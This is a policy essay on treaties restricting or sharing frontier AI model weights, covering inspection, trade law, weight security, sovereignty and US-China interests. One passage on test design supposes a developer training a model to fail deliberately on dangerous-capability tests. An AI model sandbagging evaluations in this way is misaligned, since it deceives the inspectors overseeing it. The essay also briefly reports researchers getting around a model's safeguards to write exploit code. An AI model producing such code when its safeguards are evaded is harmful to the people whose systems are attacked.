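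In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90% of American production capacity, began to support a global ban on chemical weapons. Its members no longer made them, so a ban would cost them no sales. They also preferred to help write the rules rather than have others write them. In 1989 diplomats met representatives of about 95% of the world's chemical production in Canberra, and after that an industry group met regularly in Geneva to advise the negotiators.

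The companies asked for more inspection than governments wanted. In 1991 they proposed random visits to a much wider range of plants, which would spread the burden beyond the Western firms that made most of the listed chemicals. The US government liked the idea at first but then worried about sensitive military sites that stored such chemicals. Negotiators adopted only part of the proposal. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that protecting military secrets was a much greater problem in the negotiations than protecting commercial secrets, although American negotiators often stressed the commercial ones.

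Inspections still posed a commercial risk. The team for a trial inspection at a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana, included a company engineer who did not know the plant and had orders to spy. In two and a half days of looking around and reading records, the engineer learned enough to save a competitor significant time and money. This was probably a worst case, since a real inspector would have had other work to do and closer supervision. The study concluded that inspections might add only marginally to industrial espionage, because bribing an employee would be easier.

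Members had to restrict chemical trade with non-members, so staying out of the treaty could also have cost American companies about $600 million a year, according to FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC*. In a letter urging the Senate to act, quoted in FAS's *Business backs the CWC*, the association's president, Fred Webber, called the industry the nation's largest exporter, with $60 billion in foreign sales. The Senate approved the convention in April 1997, five days before it came into force.

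AI developers have few of these incentives. A frontier model is a closed developer's main product, whereas chemical firms had already left the nerve gas business. No existing treaty threatens AI companies with lost exports if their governments stay out, and a restriction treaty might reduce their exports. They would also be risking more than the chemical firms did, because a copy of the weights would save a competitor nearly all of the development work, while the engineer at Luling could have saved a competitor only some of it.

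American AI companies with closed models would have more to lose from inspections than companies that publish their weights, just as American chemical companies in the early 1990s had more to lose than foreign ones that used older processes. Moonshot AI, for example, has already published the weights of its best models, so an inspector could steal its data and training methods but not much else. American developers would probably expect to lose more than they gained from reciprocal inspections.

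Concern for their reputations could still persuade AI developers to accept inspection, as it did the chemical companies. Several frontier developers already let the American and British testing institutes examine models before release. But they do so voluntarily and for friendly governments, and admitting inspectors chosen partly by a rival would be a much bigger concession.

### Trade agreements that protect secrets

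A treaty on weights would also have to fit with trade agreements that protect commercial secrets. The broadest is TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, in force since 1995. Article 39 requires members to give people a way to stop others from dishonestly acquiring, using or disclosing their secret information. The information must have commercial value because it is secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights of a closed model seem to meet these conditions, but published weights do not, even if their licence restricts commercial use.

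Article 39 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, deals mainly with competitors who steal secrets or break contracts. It limits what governments may do with the test data that companies submit to get medicines and farm chemicals approved, but it does not clearly stop a government from demanding other secrets under its own law. Article 73 lets a member withhold information if it thinks disclosure would harm its essential security. A government that did not want to hand over weights could rely on that article indefinitely.

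Some newer trade agreements protect source code, the instructions that programmers write. Article 14.17 of the CPTPP, whose members include Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, bars a government from demanding access to a foreign company's source code as a condition of letting it sell or use the software in that country. The rule covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. Article 19.16 of the USMCA, which covers the United States, Mexico and Canada, has no such limits and also protects algorithms expressed in the code. But it lets a regulator or court demand the code and algorithms for a specific investigation or inspection, with safeguards against disclosure.

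Weights are probably not source code in the ordinary sense, because no programmer writes them and nobody can read them. A lawyer might argue that they are part of an algorithm, which in the USMCA means a defined sequence of steps for solving a problem. No tribunal appears to have ruled on this. But the programs that train and run a model are certainly source code, and an inspector might well need to see them.

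None of this would prevent a restriction treaty with inspections. The trade agreements have exceptions for national security, and governments that signed a new treaty could agree that, among themselves, it overrides the trade agreements. The USMCA's exception for inspections covers its members' own regulators, so the simplest arrangement might be for a national agency to demand the code and accompany the international inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention already works through national authorities of this kind.

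A sharing treaty would be more difficult. These agreements don't stop a company from giving weights away or a government from paying for a licence, but forcing a company to hand them over would be expensive. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, so the American government might owe compensation for taking them. A frontier model may be worth much more to its owner than it cost to build.

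The pandemic showed how reluctant governments are to force such transfers. In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to suspend several protections for Covid-19 products, including those for undisclosed information. Twenty months later, its members agreed on a much narrower decision about vaccine patents that did not oblige companies to share manufacturing know-how. A patent without know-how is of limited use to a factory, but someone who receives weights can run the model almost at once, which makes the transfer more useful to the recipient and riskier for the owner. Harack and colleagues expect the risk of misuse by the recipient to remain the main limit on agreements to transfer AI knowledge, even with better verification tools.

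Support for source-code clauses has weakened too. The United States stopped backing them in the World Trade Organization's talks on digital trade in October 2023, partly to leave room for regulating technology companies. The text that most participants settled on in 2024 omits them.

### Confirming a model without seeing it

Researchers have proposed several ways for inspectors to check a model without learning its secrets. The simplest uses a cryptographic hash, a code that is calculated from a file and identifies it. When training ends, the developer gives the inspectors a hash of the model's weights. They cannot work out the weights from the hash, but they can later use it to check whether a file is the one declared.

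With a 256-bit hash, a developer would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or 3.4 × 10³⁸, to find two different files with the same hash. A billion computers making a trillion attempts a second each would take roughly 11 billion years. But a hash only identifies the file the developer declared. It doesn't show what the model can do, and inspectors would have no hash for an undeclared model.

A zero-knowledge proof can go further. It lets a developer prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. In this case the statement would be that there are weights w for which

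H(w) = h and M(w, x) = y,

where x is a test question, y is the answer and M is the procedure for running the model. The inspector learns that the declared model really gave that answer, but does not see the weights.

The method turns the whole computation into equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so if the inspector picks one point at random from p possible ones, a false claim passes with a probability of at most d/p. For a degree of a billion and 10⁷⁶ possible points, that is at most one chance in 10⁶⁷. Further encryption keeps the values at that point secret. In the usual versions, however, the inspector has to know M, so the proof protects the weights but reveals the architecture.

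The main drawback is that the proofs are slow to produce. In an early measurement, running a model with a proof took about 500,000 times as long as running it normally, so an answer that normally takes one second would take nearly six days. Methods have since improved. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang proved a full pass through a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. An ordinary pass through a model of that size takes less than a second on a data-centre chip, so the slowdown was still around a thousandfold or more.

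Inspectors could tolerate a thousandfold slowdown if they checked only a few answers from a small model, but proving an entire training run is not feasible for now. At that slowdown, proving a 100-day run on 29,000 chips would take the equivalent of 29 million chips for 100 days. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide.

Secure hardware is much faster. Some chips can create a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that runs only approved programs and encrypts the data so that no one outside, including the machine's owner, can read it. The chip then signs a statement of what it ran, using a secret key built in at the factory. Scher and Thiergart suggest that one country could test another's model this way without either seeing the other's secrets, and could check that the tested weights matched those in use.

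They also doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, and later evidence supports them. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. They attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted the signing keys from sealed areas on Intel and AMD processors. The researchers also used the same weakness to forge proof that a program was running securely on Nvidia's AI chips. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a government would have to machines on its own territory.

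Even if a chip's design were perfect, governments would still have to trust whoever made it. The Chinese government would have to trust American designs, and both the Chinese and American governments would have to trust factories in Taiwan. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on features inside chips, and say that insecure chips might have to be replaced. They also want engineers to develop ways to scan a finished chip and check that its circuits match the published design.

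The remaining option is a jointly guarded data centre like the one Harack and colleagues propose. The developer would bring encrypted weights there, and jointly approved software would unlock them, run the tests and erase everything. The software could report only whether the model passed, much as the chemical inspectors' test reports only whether a listed substance is present. A thousand yes-or-no results contain at most 1,000 bits of information, compared with 16 trillion bits in a 2-terabyte file, so the results could not reveal the weights and would be nearly useless for distillation.

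The two sides would still disagree about how much of the testing to keep secret. Inspectors want to hide the questions so that the developer cannot prepare the model for them, while the developer wants to check that the software does not secretly copy the weights. Harack and colleagues recommend making the equipment and software open to both sides and keeping only the test content secret. Even then, a developer might train its model to fail on purpose when a question looked like a test of dangerous abilities. An army might refuse to submit its models at all, since a rival could learn something about their abilities from a pass or a fail.

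Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing facilities "a tall order". They suggest that physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. This is true, but it makes the political problem worse. Until privacy-preserving methods work, a treaty would have to rely on inspectors walking through the buildings, which exposes more than any other kind of inspection.

### Keeping weights from thieves

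All of these arrangements assume that a government or company that promises to keep its weights secure can do so. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND described 38 ways of stealing weights, from bribing employees to breaking into the building. They also set out five levels of security, each defined by the kind of attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
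|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, with $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, with $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people for several months, with $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 people for a year, with $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people for years, with up to $1 billion |

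RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach security level 5, and that doing so would require help from national security agencies. The standard is hard to meet for a company that serves customers, because copies of the weights must be stored on thousands of servers, often in several countries.

Developers have improved since then, but they started far below that standard. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced stronger protections, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights. It said these should stop most criminals but did not claim they would stop sophisticated state attackers. No developer appears to have publicly claimed since then to meet RAND's highest level. The lack of any confirmed theft up to December 2025 is only mildly reassuring, since a competent spy would leave few traces.

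Theft by insiders is a particular worry. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese companies. The charges did not involve model weights, but the files described how Google built the systems on which it trains its models. An inspection regime would have to avoid making this kind of theft easier.

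A restriction treaty could make theft more attractive. A billion-dollar operation to steal weights costs more than training many leading models, so at present a state with enough chips might as well train its own. If the treaty prohibited such training and inspectors could detect it, stealing an existing copy would become the easiest way to cheat. Inspectors could help by checking each site's security, but their reports would list its weaknesses and so need as much protection as the weights.

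A sharing treaty would give thieves more places to steal the weights from, and they would need to succeed at only one. If each of 20 holders independently has a 2% chance of losing the weights in a given year, the chance that at least one loses them is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The real figure would probably be higher, because a science ministry receiving its first frontier model is unlikely to guard it as well as the company that built it.

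## Sovereignty and what states without frontier models would get

The risk of theft is a reason to keep the number of parties that hold model weights small. But a treaty that did this would leave the technology with a few American and Chinese companies, and governments without a frontier model would want something in return for signing. The nuclear powers faced a similar demand in the 1960s.

### The nuclear bargain

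The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons because each had tested one before 1967. Under Article II, all other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons or seek help in making them.

In exchange, they received two promises. Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for it. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on an early end to the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

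Inspectors check that non-nuclear states keep their promise, in Article II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, not to acquire nuclear weapons. Nobody has similar powers over Article IV, on sharing peaceful nuclear technology, or Article VI, on disarmament, and many non-nuclear states have complained for decades that the nuclear powers honour them poorly. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose restrictions also affected countries that had joined the treaty. In 2008 the group made an exception for India, which had never joined the treaty, allowing it to take part in civil nuclear trade while keeping its nuclear weapons.

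The record on disarmament is mixed. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, mostly through American and Russian cuts. But all five nuclear powers are modernising their weapons, and New START has expired without a replacement. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

The non-nuclear states also lost much of their leverage. Their promise took effect when they joined, while Article VI has no deadline. They could have refused to renew the treaty when its original 25-year term ended, but in 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. A government considering a similar deal on AI would do well to ask for fixed dates and regular renewal.

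Hosted access resembles an offer in Article V of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that no country ever used. In the 1960s some engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions. The nuclear powers promised to provide this service cheaply to other states, without charging for research and development, but they would have kept control of the devices.

### What a bargain on weights would exchange

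Under a restriction treaty, the equivalent of Article II would be a promise not to hold or host certain weights. Even countries that could not train a frontier model would give something up by making this promise. Any ministry can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3 for free, and a treaty that stopped later releases would end that benefit. The compensation would therefore have to be at least as good as what Chinese companies already give away.

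States without frontier models would have some bargaining power, because a single country outside the treaty could host restricted model weights for the whole world. A small country with a good internet connection would matter more to this treaty than to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, because it could undermine this one without uranium or engineers.

The equivalent of Article IV would be access to models. For Article VI, frontier states could promise to limit their own military use of AI, or to publish restricted weights after a delay, once defenders had prepared. A publication date would be much easier to check than progress towards disarmament. But some models, such as those that could help someone make a biological weapon, might never be safe to publish.

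Nuclear suppliers can offer civil technology because reactor fuel differs physically from weapons material, so they can sell the fuel without selling the means to enrich it. Most power reactors use uranium with 3% to 5% uranium-235, while weapons typically use about 90%. A country would still need an enrichment plant to make a bomb from fresh reactor fuel, and inspectors can look for one. The separation is imperfect because spent fuel contains plutonium, and enriching uranium to reactor grade takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

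AI models have no such intermediate step. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for the general public and has strong safeguards. These include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block potentially harmful requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defending computer systems. A government that received Fable 5's weights would have most of what it needed to recreate Mythos 5, because the weights would not include the classifiers and fine-tuning could remove the other safeguards.

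Classifiers cannot cleanly separate defensive from offensive uses, because defenders and attackers both ask a model to find software flaws. Anthropic therefore set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. A developer might reduce a model's biological risks by leaving research on dangerous viruses out of the training data, but this would be harder for cyberattacks, because finding flaws is so close to ordinary programming.

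### The American order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it received a letter from the US Commerce Department, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

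Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationalities immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept working.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that such a narrow finding did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

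Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI. The company had an interest in playing down the problem. But if the result is right, the order cut foreigners off from a hosted model even though they could get the same ability elsewhere.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including for foreigners inside the United States, as Cyber Security News reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also raised more false alarms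 in routine programming. The company had also promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about failed safeguards.

The government left open the possibility of another shutdown. The Tunisian website Noqta (2026) told its readers in the Middle East and North Africa that, according to Lutnick's letter, the controls could return if "circumstances change" or Anthropic broke its commitments. Fortune (2026) described a continuing risk that the government would turn the models off whenever it saw fit.

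### Is hosted access an export?

The Commerce Department had previously held that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Companies had relied on three of its advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Mayer Brown points out that Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. This suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department lacked that power.

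Lutnick's letter cited two other powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows the department to require a licence when goods or technology might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for this concern, but found no precedent for using the second power to restrict every foreigner.

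An American customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing partly that the department had exceeded its authority. The withdrawal removed most of the urgency, and the legal question may stay open until the government tries something similar again. China's draft catalogue of controlled technology, by contrast, leaves use through programming interfaces unrestricted.

A treaty banning "transfers" of weights would have to specify whether the ban covers hosted access. If it did, states with frontier models could not offer that access as compensation to states without them. If it did not, a country could comply with the treaty while giving foreigners unlimited use of a dangerous model.

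### Reactions abroad

According to *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026), institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had gained access to Anthropic's earlier Mythos model. The June order made no exception for allies. Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI for help with cyber defence, but OpenAI is subject to the same American law. Two weeks later, the American government had also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

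South Korea was already running a state-backed competition to develop Korean-language models. Sung Kim, the founder of the Korean company Upstage, called AI a "strategic national asset" and said the country should become as self-reliant as it could.

Chinese companies took advantage of the shutdown. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after it, with a message that a few people should not be able to withdraw advanced AI, and its shares rose by more than 30% on the Monday. A day after Z.ai's release, Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own open model, based on Alibaba's Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) say in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that none of this was a coincidence. That may be true of the marketing, but both releases must have been well advanced before the order, because training a model takes longer than a day.

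Meanwhile, the American government had started a programme to promote exports of American AI, and 78 companies had applied to join by July. *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) cites a Politico report that industry executives feared the June order would undercut the programme's sales pitch.

Anthropic wanted to keep serving its foreign customers and could not, which is worrying for a government that rents its AI. A more generous contract with the company would have made no difference. Continued access would have required a promise from the American government, which is the main reason to put guarantees of access in a treaty.

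### Why governments want their own copy

AI sovereignty is a government's ability to make its own decisions about the AI its country uses. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) finds four main motives for seeking it: keeping critical systems secure and running, capturing some of AI's economic value, having models that suit local languages and laws, and gaining influence over international rules.

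Holding weights helps somewhat with all of these, but most clearly with keeping systems running, because neither the developer nor its government can switch off a downloaded copy. *Open-weight AI* (2026), an article for the World Economic Forum, compares holding weights to owning instead of renting. Its author works for Reflection, which signed the July letter in favour of open weights, but the comparison describes the June shutdown quite accurately.

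Starting from an existing base model also saves a country most of the cost of making its own, and its developers can add local languages and knowledge through fine-tuning. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that Singapore's national model and K2-Think, from the United Arab Emirates, both build on Alibaba's Qwen. Sharma (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Southeast Asia's leading regional models deliberately use both American and Chinese bases, which spreads the risk of relying on either.

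Price also matters. In June, Gordon gave the price of a million tokens (fragments of text) of output as $50 for Fable 5 and $3.48 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Providing 2,000 tokens a day to each of 5 million people would cost about $183 million a year with Fable 5 and about $13 million with V4 Pro, excluding any charge for the questions. The two models are not equally good, but a finance ministry might well decide that the cheaper one was good enough.

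### Chips, cloud services and the next release

A country that holds weights still needs somewhere to run them. Tanner and colleagues conclude that almost no country can be independent at every level, because AI also depends on minerals, energy, chips, networks, data and skilled people, and a few countries dominate several of these. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a government works out where it depends on others and finds several suppliers for each need.

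Owning the weights did not free Malaysia from dependence on other countries. In 2025, it announced a sovereign AI system, a DeepSeek model running on Huawei chips, but retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. Sharma observes that the episode revealed American leverage over Malaysia as well as the system's Chinese origin.

Sharma compares China's free models with its sale of telephone networks to poorer countries. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in credit for a national network. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia lost bargaining power and later had to split a follow-on contract between ZTE and Huawei to recover some. With AI, companies give the model away and make money from related services and agreements. Alibaba's Qwen, for example, brings customers to the company's cloud service, and large businesses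 that want to host Kimi K3 for others must negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot AI.

For now this dependence is fairly easy to reverse. Sharma says that moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, and that a ministry can switch to an American base model within months. But she thinks switching will become harder if a country's software and trained engineers come to rely on one family of models. Chinese developers are also tying their models more closely to Chinese chips. DeepSeek's latest model, released in the spring, could run on chips from eight Chinese companies on its first day.

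A country that keeps its copy of a model's weights but receives no further releases falls behind gradually, whereas one that rents access can lose it overnight. How much falling behind matters depends on the use. A tax office could work with the same model for years, but a cyber-defence agency could not, because attackers would soon have better ones.

Future releases are not certain either, and no importing country has a right to them. Alicia García Herrero, an economist quoted in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), points out that companies cannot charge much for a model that anyone can download, and doubts that Chinese developers can stay profitable this way. They might publish less if investors lost patience. The Chinese government could also use its new export controls to stop releases.

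### What the World AI Cooperation Organization promises

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) might seem the natural place to create such a right. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and ten African countries among its 29 founding signatories in July 2026. By 9 November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, the financial news outlet Yicai reported. China became the first country to ratify the agreement on 6 November, in a vote covered by Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

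The agreement sets out WAICO's purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership. The published descriptions address openness only through general support for an open-source ecosystem, which RCC lists among WAICO's functions. Three days after the signing, Xinhua described plans to run training and joint research and to "encourage" members to build such an ecosystem together.

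Xinhua also assured prospective members that joining would not unnecessarily constrain their AI development. That assurance must have made it easier to sign, but it applies to China as well. The agreement binds its members to take part in an organisation, and the published descriptions mention no provision that would let Togo complain if Chinese companies stopped releasing weights.

WAICO could still be useful. President Xi has promised training for developing countries, cooperation centres and an AI system for weather warnings. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, says little is known about WAICO's funding or how it will work, and that so far it seems mostly to bring together things China already does with individual countries. She also thinks that, after the sudden changes in American policy, China may look like the more predictable partner.

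### Three designs for a sharing treaty

A treaty that did create a right to AI could provide it in three main ways.

| Design | What members would get | Who would probably pay | Who could cut off supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed hosted access | Use of a frontier model over the internet | Users, with subsidies from the supplier's government | The supplier or its government |
| Escrowed weights | A copy, if the supplier broke its promise | The members, for storage and security | Whoever decides on release |
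| Pooled computing | A share of a jointly owned data centre | The members, perhaps according to income | The host country and the makers of the chips |

Guaranteed hosted access is the easiest to start, because the service already exists and the weights stay where they are. The supplier's government would promise not to interrupt it. But almost every government would demand an exception for national security. The American government gave that reason for the June shutdown, so a guarantee with the exception would have permitted it. The US Senate would be unlikely to approve a guarantee without the exception.

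A more modest guarantee might survive, such as 90 days' notice before any interruption. Members could also insist on suppliers in different countries. If each of two suppliers had an independent 5% chance of being unavailable on a given day, both would be unavailable on only 0.25% of days. Two American suppliers would not be independent, and Japan might have lost access to both at once.

Under an escrow arrangement, a developer would deposit an encrypted copy of its weights with a third party, which would release them if the supplier cut members off without good reason. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs something similar for nuclear fuel. Its reserve in Kazakhstan holds about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, paid for with $150 million in donations, including $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett. A country that complies with safeguards can buy from the reserve if its normal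 supply fails, and the country that stopped supplying it does not decide whether it can. No country appears to have needed the reserve so far.

Members could avoid trusting a single custodian by dividing the decryption key. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key s is hidden in a polynomial,

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹,

where the other coefficients are random. Each of n governments receives one point on the curve. Any k of them can combine their points to find f(0), which is s, while k − 1 of them learn nothing if the calculation is done with remainders after division by a large prime number.

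It takes k of the n governments to release the weights and n − k + 1 to block a release, so no value of k protects against both obstruction and collusion. With nine governments and k = 7, three could block a justified release. With k = 3, it would take seven to block one, but any three could secretly combine their points and take the weights if they also had the encrypted file.

A more serious weakness of escrow is that a release cannot be undone. The fuel bank can sell one reactor load and continue to monitor it, but a government that received weights could copy them for anyone. The escrowed copy would also have to be held outside the supplier's country to be very useful, and the supplier's government could refuse an export licence for it. Developers would have to deposit every new version, or members would be protected only against losing access to older models.

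In the third design, members would buy chips together and run models in their own data centre. If a chip cost $30,000, 10,000 of them would cost $300 million, or $10 million for each of 30 countries, not counting buildings, electricity and staff. CERN, the European physics laboratory, divides its costs among its members largely according to national income, and a similar rule would reduce the amount poor countries had to pay.

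Shared ownership does not guarantee supply. In the 1970s Iran bought a stake in Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company based in France, and lent about $1 billion towards its plant. Iran received no enriched uranium after the 1979 revolution, when the two sides fell into a long dispute over the contract. Iranian officials have often cited this as a reason to enrich uranium at home. Members of a joint AI data centre would have a little more protection, because chips that are already installed keep working if the manufacturer's government bans further sales. But the host country could still cut off their access, and the chips would need replacing after a few years.

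Combining escrow with pooled computing would solve some of these problems. If a supplier broke its promise, the members could unlock the weights, but only inside the joint data centre. They would then have hosted access that the supplier could not switch off, and no single government would receive a copy. A restriction treaty could permit this, since the weights would stay in one guarded place. The arrangement would still need a developer willing to deposit its best model and a government willing to allow it. At present, only companies in the United States and China have models that other countries would much want deposited.

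## Why the United States and China have not bound themselves

American and Chinese companies make nearly all the strongest models, so no treaty on weights would achieve much unless both governments joined. Each would like the other to show restraint, but they would want different things restricted. The Chinese government benefits from the open publication of weights, which a treaty restricting their release would limit. The American government relies on a lead in closed models and on its control of advanced chips, and does not want to give up either in negotiations.

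### Chinese interests

Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. The four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, more than eight times as much as their Chinese counterparts. Publishing weights partly makes up for the gap, because developers elsewhere improve the models at their own expense. Webster (2026) adds in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that a company short of chips struggles to serve customers while training its next model. Publishing weights eases that strain because people who download a model run it on their own chips.

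Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers. Liang said it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, and Nvidia also benefits from CUDA, the programming platform that most AI developers use. When a leading model's weights are public, Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to run it well, which gives customers a reason to buy them.

The models bring China influence abroad. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the past year, and that developers have made more than 200,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor quoted by Cheung and Wang, expects countries that adopt such models to also accept Chinese technical standards, and calls this "using technology to carry rules".

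The commercial reasons for openness are less settled. A product director at Z.ai said in 2025 that American customers would not accept models hosted by a Chinese company, so Z.ai had to publish its weights to reach them. But ByteDance keeps its main models closed, and Alibaba has held back the weights of some of its best models.

Chinese experts are also debating whether to control the strongest models more tightly. At a meeting convened by the Supreme People's Court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers would only have to file paperwork for basic open-source technology. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and technology vital to national security would generally stay unpublished. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to ban publication of any weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Cheung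 and Wang found in August that tiers had gained support but had not reached legislation. The export catalogue that the ministries drafted in October, with its restricted and prohibited lists, is a step toward them.

Webster thinks the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance openness against control. In a July speech, President Xi called for more "open source and openness" and also for AI to remain secure and controllable. Until China settles its own limits, it is unlikely to want a treaty that fixes them, particularly one written with the United States, its main rival.

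### American interests

A ban on publishing frontier weights would have little effect on the leading American companies, which keep their best models closed, but limits on training or holding such models would threaten their lead. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described that lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. An official who believes this will see any limit on American developers as a security risk.

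The American government's strongest source of leverage is its control over the sale of advanced processors. Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best AI chip that Chinese companies could buy with a licence. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. The United States could therefore offer chips in return for limits on open weights, but it would give up what many officials think keeps it ahead.

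That offer may be losing value. Bessent noted that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while they tried to build their own supply, though he thought they were probably many years behind. If he is right, the American government can wait, but otherwise it would get more in exchange for its chips now than later.

Officials also want other countries to build on American AI, and the June shutdown of Anthropic's models has already made that harder. According to the Just Security article, restricting American open weights would make it harder still by sending foreign developers to Chinese models. A treaty that also bound Chinese companies would avoid this shift, but American companies could then no longer try to win back users with their own open models.

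President Trump dislikes binding rules on AI. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later he wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, and Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, point out in The Wire China that even the domestic testing programme in his executive order of 2 June is voluntary.

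A president who wanted a treaty would still need two-thirds of the Senate to approve it. Bill Clinton signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in 1996, and the Senate rejected it three years later by 51 votes to 48. China has also signed that treaty but not ratified it.

### The distillation dispute

The best Chinese models are three to seven months behind America's, a smaller gap than one might expect if Chinese developers have a twentieth of America's computing power. American officials say distillation is much of the reason the gap is so small. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok "since at least late 2024" (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*).

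ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports allegations that the companies sent requests by several routes to get around access restrictions, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew about this.

The Chinese foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that a commerce ministry spokesperson defended distillation as a practice that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The spokesperson threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

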